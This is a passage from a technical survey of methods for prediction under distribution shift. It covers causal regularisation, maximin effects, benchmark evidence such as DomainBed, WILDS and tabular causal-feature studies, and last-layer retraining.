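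Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, drop the assumptions of an undisturbed environment and a linear model, and require only finite second moments. Without a reference environment, R₁ − R₀ can decrease without limit in some directions, so it may have no minimum. They replace the negative eigenvalues of G with their absolute values to make the difference a non-negative penalty. Half the pooled error plus γ/2 times this penalty equals the largest error over all distributions whose second-moment matrix is at most the training average plus γ/2 times the matrix that defines the penalty.

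This guarantee covers only stability, not causation. On the original running example, the path still ends at (2, 0). A moderate setting of γ = 5 does better, giving weights of (1.10, 0.16) and errors of 0.41 and 0.34 in training and 0.92 at s = −2.

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, use only one environment. If y is a function of its causes plus independent noise, the causal predictor's average squared error is the same at every predicted value. Their method penalises variation in this error across predicted values, which amounts to comparing artificial environments made by reweighting cases according to their predictions. Identifying the causal function requires a further orthogonality condition. In the running example with s = 1 alone, the method would return ordinary least squares, because with Gaussian data the errors of least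 squares are independent of its predictions and the penalty is zero. This agrees with the earlier result that one Gaussian environment is not enough to identify the causal function.

### Maximin effects

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, make no assumption about how the differences arise. They let the regression coefficients vary between groups of data and look for the single vector β that explains the most variance in the worst group:

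maximise over β the minimum over groups of E[y²] − E[(y − βᵀx)²]

If the inputs have the same distribution in every group, the solution is the weighted average of the groups' coefficient vectors whose predictions have the smallest variance. An effect that is positive in some groups and negative in others therefore tends to drop out, while one that has the same sign in every group is kept at a conservative size.

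In their example, two independent inputs with variance 1 have coefficients 1 and η, with η spread evenly between −4 and 6. Pooled least squares gives (1, 1), which explains a variance of 2η, so when η is negative it predicts worse than always predicting zero. The maximin solution is (1, 0), which explains a variance of 1 whatever the value of η. If η ranged from 2 to 6, the maximin solution would be (1, 2).

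In the running example, the maximin solution for s = 1 and s = 2 is (2/3, 1/3), the best predictor for s = 1. It keeps x₂ because x₂ helps in both environments. Adding a third environment with s = −2 makes the solution exactly x₁. The maximin criterion discards x₂ only when its relation to y reverses within the training data, whereas EILLS can discard x₂ once that relation varies enough.

The input distributions differ here, so the geometric form does not apply directly. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) handles such cases by defining the effect relative to a target population, so the effect changes with that population's input distribution.

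### A separate penalty for each input

Gu and colleagues, who proved that finding an invariant set is NP-hard, also propose an estimator that avoids the full search. After scaling each input to a pooled variance of 1, it minimises

½·(pooled error of β) + γ·Σ w_j·|β_j|

The weight w_j measures how much predictions that use input j vary across environments. For each set of at most k inputs that contains j, one computes the root mean square difference between the best linear predictions in each environment and the best pooled ones. The smallest of these values is w_j, so an input that belongs to some invariant set of at most k inputs gets no penalty.

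For s = 1 and s = 2 with k = 1, x₁ has weight 0 and x₂ has weight 0.085. As γ rises, the solution moves in a straight line from the pooled predictor to x₁, which it reaches when γ = 4.74.

| γ | Weights | Error at s = 1 | Error at s = 2 | Error at s = −2 | Beats x₁ for s between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.53, 0.32) | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.04 | 0.51 and 4.16 |
| 2.37 | (0.76, 0.16) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.04 | 0.28 and 7.55 |
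| 4.74 or more | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |

EILLS and FAIR jump at some penalty weight from using a misleading input to dropping it, but this path is continuous. In general, the estimator reaches the invariant coefficients if EILLS's identification condition holds, every cause belongs to an invariant set of at most k inputs, and γ is at least the largest value of

|average covariance of input j with ε| / w_j

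over the inputs that bias the pooled fit. Here ε is again the part of y that its causes leave unexplained. For s = 1 and s = 1.1, this threshold is about 220. For s = 2 and s = 1/2, x₂ is invariant on its own and gets no penalty, so the estimator stays at the pooled solution (2/3, 4/15) for every γ.

Below the threshold, the solution is a maximin effect over a set of hypothetical environments. In each environment, the covariance between input j and y may differ from its pooled value by up to γ·w_j, but the covariances among the inputs must equal their pooled values. In the running example, changing s also changes the covariance between x₁ and x₂, so the guarantee does not cover s = −2.

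Gu and colleagues compared the methods on daily stock returns, tuning each on the same validation period. For one property company, their estimator explained 13% of the variance in the worst of four later periods. By the same measure, causal Dantzig, anchor regression and DRIG all did worse than predicting zero. The pattern was the same for a second company, where their estimator explained 5%. Two stocks are a small test, but there is no obvious reason why market relations would change only through added noise.

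### What the choice requires

| Method | Future shifts it guards against | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant predictor | Any change in how environment-specific features arise | The relation of the invariant features to y |
| Anchor regression | Shifts in means along the anchor's directions, up to a chosen size | All causal coefficients |
| DRIG | Changes in means and variances in directions seen in training, up to a chosen size | All causal coefficients |
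| Causal regularisation | The same, but only for disturbances to the inputs | All causal coefficients and the noise in y |
| Maximin effects | Relations that are weighted averages of those in training | The distribution of the inputs |
| Gu and colleagues' estimator | Changes in each input's covariance with y, larger for inputs that varied more | The inputs' covariances with one another |

The size parameters are measured relative to the differences seen in training. In the DRIG example, guarding against t = 1 requires γ = 2. If the second environment had raised the variances by only 0.1, it would require γ = 20. The more alike the training environments are, the further the analyst has to extrapolate from them. Shen and colleagues suggest setting γ from knowledge of the subject, or from labelled cases in the new environment if there are any. Cross-validation on the training environments cannot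 be used to estimate how much larger future shifts will be.

If future shifts act on variables that no training environment disturbed, the training data may not determine the worst-case error. For such problems, *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) takes the worst case over every model compatible with the training data. In its linear setting, robust methods rank very differently when the data determine the worst-case error than when they do not.

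Unlabelled cases from the new environment can sometimes help us decide which predictor to use. In the running example, the covariance between x₁ and x₂ is s/2, so we can use the inputs alone to check whether s lies in the interval where the pooled predictor is better. To infer s this way, we need to know that x₂ is an effect of y and that only its response to y has changed.

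## What experiments on benchmarks and real data show

Training data cannot show whether an invariant relation will hold in a new environment, so researchers also test predictors on environments held out of training. A few systems allow a stricter test because experimenters can intervene on them to check what causes what. In image, text and tabular benchmarks, the causal relations are usually unknown. On these benchmarks, methods designed to find invariant relations have rarely beaten training on pooled data, and researchers disagree about why.

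### Gene deletions in yeast

Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, used invariant causal prediction (ICP) to predict what happens when a gene is missing. Their data give the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 samples that each lack one gene. The test had four steps:

1. Divide the deletion samples into five blocks. Train on four of them and the ordinary samples, and keep the fifth for testing. Repeat until each block has served as the test block.
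2. Treat the ordinary samples as one environment and all the deletion samples as the other.
3. Run ICP with each gene as the target, with an error probability of 1%, on many random subsamples.
4. Rank the pairs "gene A affects gene B" by how often ICP selects them, and compare the top pairs with the held-out deletions.

Putting all the deletions into one environment reduces statistical power but makes the method less sensitive to deletions that disturb more than the intended gene.

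A prediction counted as confirmed if, in the sample without gene A, the activity of both genes lay outside the range of all other samples. About one in 850 of the 9.1 million possible pairs met this criterion. Seven of ICP's top 20 pairs met it, including the first four. Twenty pairs chosen at random would include at most 0.03 confirmed pairs on average.

Pairs can meet the criterion by chance. Every gene has its highest and lowest values in some sample, and 90% of the samples are deletion samples, so thousands of pairs would meet it even if deletions had no effect. But chance cannot explain seven hits in 20, because a prediction would meet the criterion by chance only about once in 850 tries. The criterion can also miss real effects, because a gene has only two extremes and so at most two deletions can count as its causes. Some of the 13 unconfirmed predictions may therefore be correct.

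In three of the first four pairs, the genes' systematic names indicate that they are adjacent or nearly adjacent on the same chromosome. Deleting a gene can directly damage its neighbour, so these successes may reveal little about how one gene's activity regulates another's.

Meinshausen and colleagues also reanalysed the measurements of 11 signalling molecules in immune cells, on which ICP selected nothing in the later test by Zhang and colleagues. Some of the reagents in this experiment may act on the target itself, which violates ICP's main assumption. Meinshausen and colleagues therefore ran ICP separately on each pair of the eight environments, 28 pairs in all, and combined the results, because ICP will usually select nothing on a pair in which the target is disturbed. ICP and a variant that allows hidden variables found 15 causal links. Earlier work had reported 12 of them, and the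 other three were reversals of reported links, which could be feedback. This is weaker evidence than the yeast test because it compares the output with an incomplete literature instead of with new interventions.

### Devices with a known causal graph

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two computer-controlled devices with well-understood physics. One is a wind tunnel with two fans, several barometers and a hatch. The other is a light tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and light sensors. FAIR recovered all five causes on this kind of device. The computer can set 21 variables in the wind tunnel and 32 in the light tunnel, so it can create new environments on demand.

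In one task, linear regressions predicted the reading of the first light sensor from increasingly large sets of inputs. The regression on only the reading's causes, the red, green and blue settings of the light source, had the most stable error across all environments. Regressions with additional inputs had lower training errors but did worse in environments that intervened on those inputs, directly or indirectly. The error from always predicting the training average changed only under interventions on the light settings. The theory predicts these patterns for {x₁}, {x₁, x₂} and the empty set, respectively.

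The experimenters chose the causal inputs from the known graph, so this task tests whether invariance carries over to new environments, not whether an algorithm can find it. Finding the graph was harder. Two general methods of causal discovery recovered the strong linear effects of the light source but did poorly on the nonlinear effects of the polarisers and on weak additional lights. A method for time series did about as well as random guessing in the wind tunnel, although it was designed for that kind of data. Gamella and colleagues regard the devices as a sanity check, and success on them does not guarantee success on more complex systems.

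### DomainBed and WILDS

In most applications nobody knows the causal graph, and researchers can only compare accuracy in new environments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed for this purpose. It contains seven image datasets, each with several environments. One, PACS, contains seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and researchers typically train a model on three of these styles and test it on the fourth. The paper compares nine algorithms under three rules for choosing among trained models. Carefully implemented pooled training matched or exceeded the best published results across the datasets.

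They also argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The choice of rule matters especially for invariance methods. In the running example, an analyst who tunes the penalty weight of EILLS on held-out data from s = 1 and s = 2 will choose zero, because the pooled predictor has the lowest error there. Tuning on the new environment avoids this problem but uses labels that would not be available in practice. A benchmark that tunes on the training environments can therefore understate what a method could achieve, while one that tunes on the new environment can overstate what an analyst would get from it.

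WILDS (2021) is a collection of datasets with real-world distribution shifts, such as those between tissue slides from different hospitals or online comments about different demographic groups. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most methods on the public WILDS leaderboard, including IRM and Group DRO, perform on par with pooled training. The paper's own method outperforms pooled training on almost all of the datasets it uses. Papers on newer methods often report such gains, but *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found no method consistently better than pooled training on either collection.

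Large pretrained models make the comparison harder to interpret. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that training data gathered from the web cover many styles and may include the supposedly new environment. If a model was trained on millions of sketches, its accuracy on the sketches in PACS does not measure how well it generalises to a new style. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends that benchmarks use networks trained from scratch or pretrained without labels, and test on several environments instead of one.

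### Accuracy on the line

On many benchmarks, plotting each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy in a new environment, on a suitable scale, gives points close to a rising line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, credit Miller and colleagues with naming this pattern "accuracy on the line". The pattern suggests that more accurate models are also more robust, and some researchers concluded that harmful misleading correlations are rare in practice.

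Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks lack the shifts that would make a model perform worse for using environment-specific features. An earlier version, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states that in a useful benchmark, the correlation between environment-specific features and the label must reverse in the new environment or become weak enough relative to the noise.

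The running example shows why. The table compares x₁ alone, the pooled predictor and their average in three possible test environments.

| Predictor | Average training error | Error at s = 1.5 | Error at s = 0 | Error at s = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.04 |
| Pooled | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 2.04 |

At s = 1.5, the ranking is the same as in training, so a benchmark with this test environment would show accuracy on the line and favour the pooled predictor. The ranking is reversed at s = 0 and s = −2. All three test environments differ from the training environments, but only these two show that relying on x₂ can do harm.

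Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on misleading features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. They examine widely used datasets and find accuracy on the line in most of them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger of relying on misleading features with chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of these images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on similar data and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

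Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new benchmarks. But if researchers discard every benchmark that shows accuracy on the line, they will find that misleading features do harm because they selected for that result. The theory shows which benchmarks can test for robustness, but not how often harmful shifts will occur in deployment. If most hospitals resemble the s = 1.5 case, pooled training is the better choice for most of them.

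Some evidence suggests that harmful shifts occur naturally. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found several real datasets where models that were more accurate on the training distribution were less accurate outside it. According to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, this pattern appeared in a fraction of the datasets when the selected models were more diverse.

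### Harm that averages conceal

Harmful shifts in a benchmark can be invisible in its average error. Suppose that 5% of the test cases in the running example come from s = −2 and the rest from s = 1.5. The average errors of the three predictors are 0.50, 0.35 and 0.33, so they rank the same as in training. But on the 5% from s = −2, the pooled predictor's error is four times that of x₁.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for such cases with a method called OODSelect:

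1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training environments.
2. Record which test cases each model classifies correctly in the new environment.
3. Choose a subset of these cases, of a fixed size, for which accuracy has the most negative correlation with accuracy on the training distribution. Gradient descent adjusts a weight between 0 and 1 for each case.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in choosing the subset.

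The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. TerraIncognita consists of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs.

| Dataset | Models trained | Test cases | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (WILDS) | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 (WILDS) | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
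| VLCS (DomainBed) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 (WILDS) | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita (DomainBed) | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (DomainBed) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all test cases and −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The result also held, with a weaker correlation, when the models used to choose the subset had a different type of architecture from those used to check it.

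These shares overstate how many cases stronger models do worse on. Suppose replacing a weak model with a stronger one leaves the results for 60 of 100 cases unchanged, corrects 25 errors and introduces 15 new ones. If we remove the 25 corrected cases, the stronger model is less accurate on the remaining 75, but its new errors are on only 15 of them. Cases on which all models agree make the subset larger without changing the sign of the correlation.

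Wrong labels could also produce part of the effect, because a better model contradicts a wrong label more often. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked the cases that models most often misclassified and found a correlation near zero. This suggests that general difficulty does not explain the effect, but wrong labels could still contribute if weak models match them by accident and strong models do not.

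In some of the subsets, the cases have something recognisable in common. In the X-ray data, better models did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest area. One of the pleural categories made up 68% of the subset and 61% of all test cases, a modest difference. For the tissue slides, nobody has identified what the selected cases have in common.

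Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, did not show the reversal. When they classified the images without further training, their accuracy on the selected cases rose with their accuracy on the original training distribution, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness. The models never trained specifically on these environments, so both sets of images may be equally new to them, or both may have been in their web data.

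### Causal inputs in tabular data

The most direct challenge to the use of causal features is *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). Nastl and Hardt collected 16 classification tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with natural environments. They sorted the inputs into groups using the research literature and expert advice. They classed inputs as causal if they almost certainly affect the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects them. A larger group, "arguably causal", added inputs with plausible or two-way effects. For diabetes, the causal inputs include education and former smoking, the arguably causal ones include obesity, and high blood pressure counts as an effect.

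They trained many types of model on each group, about 42,000 models in all. The main results were:

- In all 16 tasks, models with all inputs had the best accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, up to sampling error.
- In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less in the new environment for models with all inputs than for causal models.
- In all five tasks with known effects of the target, adding those effects to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new environment.
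- In the eight tasks with enough environments, IRM and four related methods never improved on ordinary models with the arguably causal inputs.
- ICP returned any causes at all in only one of the six tasks on which they report results.

They also removed single inputs and drew 500 random subsets of inputs per task. The only notable exception was predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly. In that task, leaving out the skill the question tests improved accuracy in the new environment, although this input almost certainly affects the answer.

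*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several supposedly causal inputs were not stably related to the target, while some non-causal inputs were. Nastl and Hardt did not test stability before sorting the inputs. On this reading, their study shows that the theory's assumptions fail in these datasets, but does not compare stable with unstable features. Nastl and Hardt largely agree about the assumptions. They note that social scientists do not expect causal effects to be the same everywhere, and give the example of smaller classes, which improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

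The causal groups were also very incomplete. The cautious definition left few inputs in most tasks, but the theory's guarantee applies to a predictor that uses all the target's parents.

| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models often did little more than predict the more common class. When a model omits a cause, other inputs can act as proxies for it, as *When Shift Happens* also argues for hidden variables. The arguably causal group is closer to a full set of parents, and in 15 of the 16 tasks, models using it lost accuracy in new environments by an amount indistinguishable from the loss for models using all inputs. The arguably causal inputs still gave no advantage over using all inputs, but their disadvantage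 was smaller than that of the causal inputs alone.

Nastl and Hardt chose each method's settings mainly by accuracy in the training environments, which favours settings that use every predictive feature. An analyst without labels from the new environment would often do the same, so the comparison is realistic, but it does not show how well IRM and related methods could perform with better settings.

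Nastl and Hardt suggest that using all inputs works because, if the environments are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is also the best in all others. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, but it can fail if they also depend on the label. The training and test environments of Colored MNIST, for example, are reweightings of one another, yet colour predicts opposite labels in them. The explanation therefore requires the relation between all the inputs and the target to be stable enough that the best classification doesn't change.

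Their results are consistent with mild shifts, under which the pooled predictor in the running example also predicts better than x₁ does. In their own simulations, causal inputs gave the best accuracy in a new environment only when the shift was strong.

### Retraining only the last layer

A third explanation is that pooled training may learn the invariant features well but give them too little weight in the prediction. A neural network computes features in its earlier layers, and its last layer combines them into a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this explanation by keeping the features of a trained network and refitting only its last layer. They refitted it on a small dataset in which the misleading feature no longer predicts the label, for example one with equal numbers of landbirds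 and waterbirds on each background.

This simple procedure matched or outperformed the best existing methods on benchmarks for misleading correlations. On Waterbirds, its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 92.9%. Pooled training reached about 60% in the EIIL experiments described earlier, but differences in networks and training make the comparison uncertain. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, relied considerably less on background and texture after a few minutes of retraining on one graphics processor.

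The running example works the same way if we treat x₁ and x₂ as the network's learned features. Suppose we keep the features and refit the pooled weights (10/19, 6/19) on a balanced sample, half from s = 2 and half from s = −2. The covariances of x₂ with y and with x₁ then both average to zero, so least squares gives exactly (1, 0).

The procedure is still subject to the limits on identification. The balanced sample supplies the contrast that the training environments lacked, and whoever constructs it has to know which feature is misleading. Refitting on another sample from s = 1 and s = 2 would return the same pooled weights. The result shows that a network can contain the features even when the training data are not enough to determine which of them to trust.

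*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by separating failures of the features from failures of the classifier on top of them. It finds that correcting the classifier alone can significantly improve accuracy in new environments, even with very basic algorithms. It also reports that features with the same distribution in every environment are neither necessary nor sufficient for success, as the earlier examples with x₁ and x₂ suggest.

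Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to realistic medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy for the worst group, but the retrained model remains susceptible to misleading correlations. One possible reason is that a network's features need not separate invariant from environment-specific information. If the earlier layers pass on only the combination 10·x₁ + 6·x₂, no choice of last layer can recover x₁.

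### Which explanation the evidence favours

Mild shifts explain the widest range of results, including the success of pooled training on DomainBed and WILDS and the advantage of using all inputs in the tabular tasks. In the light tunnel, where experimenters knew the causes and could make the shifts as harmful as they liked, the causal predictor was the most stable. The evidence that causal inputs generalise worse as a rule is weaker, because the sets of causes tested were incomplete and their relations to the target were sometimes unstable.

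A better benchmark would not necessarily show a large advantage for invariance methods. On Waterbirds and CelebA, where the misleading relation breaks for some groups, IRM led pooled training by only one to six percentage points in the experiments on diversity described earlier. Retraining the last layer on balanced data gave a much larger gain, which suggests that the network has often already learned useful features on such datasets and that the main thing missing is information about how to weight them. More informative environments can also supply that information. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that adding a training environment with the colour relation reversed brought the worst accuracy of ordinary baseline methods on Colored MNIST much closer to their typical accuracy.

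In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark built around misleading correlations often do poorly on another. They concluded that some of these benchmarks do not measure performance meaningfully, and they advised choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

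Nastl and Hardt place the burden of proof on those who recommend causal methods and ask for real datasets on which these methods succeed. They name two candidates from medicine, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical record system. A convincing test would need recorded environments, a misleading relation that weakens or reverses without being manipulated by the researchers, and model settings chosen without labels from the new environment.
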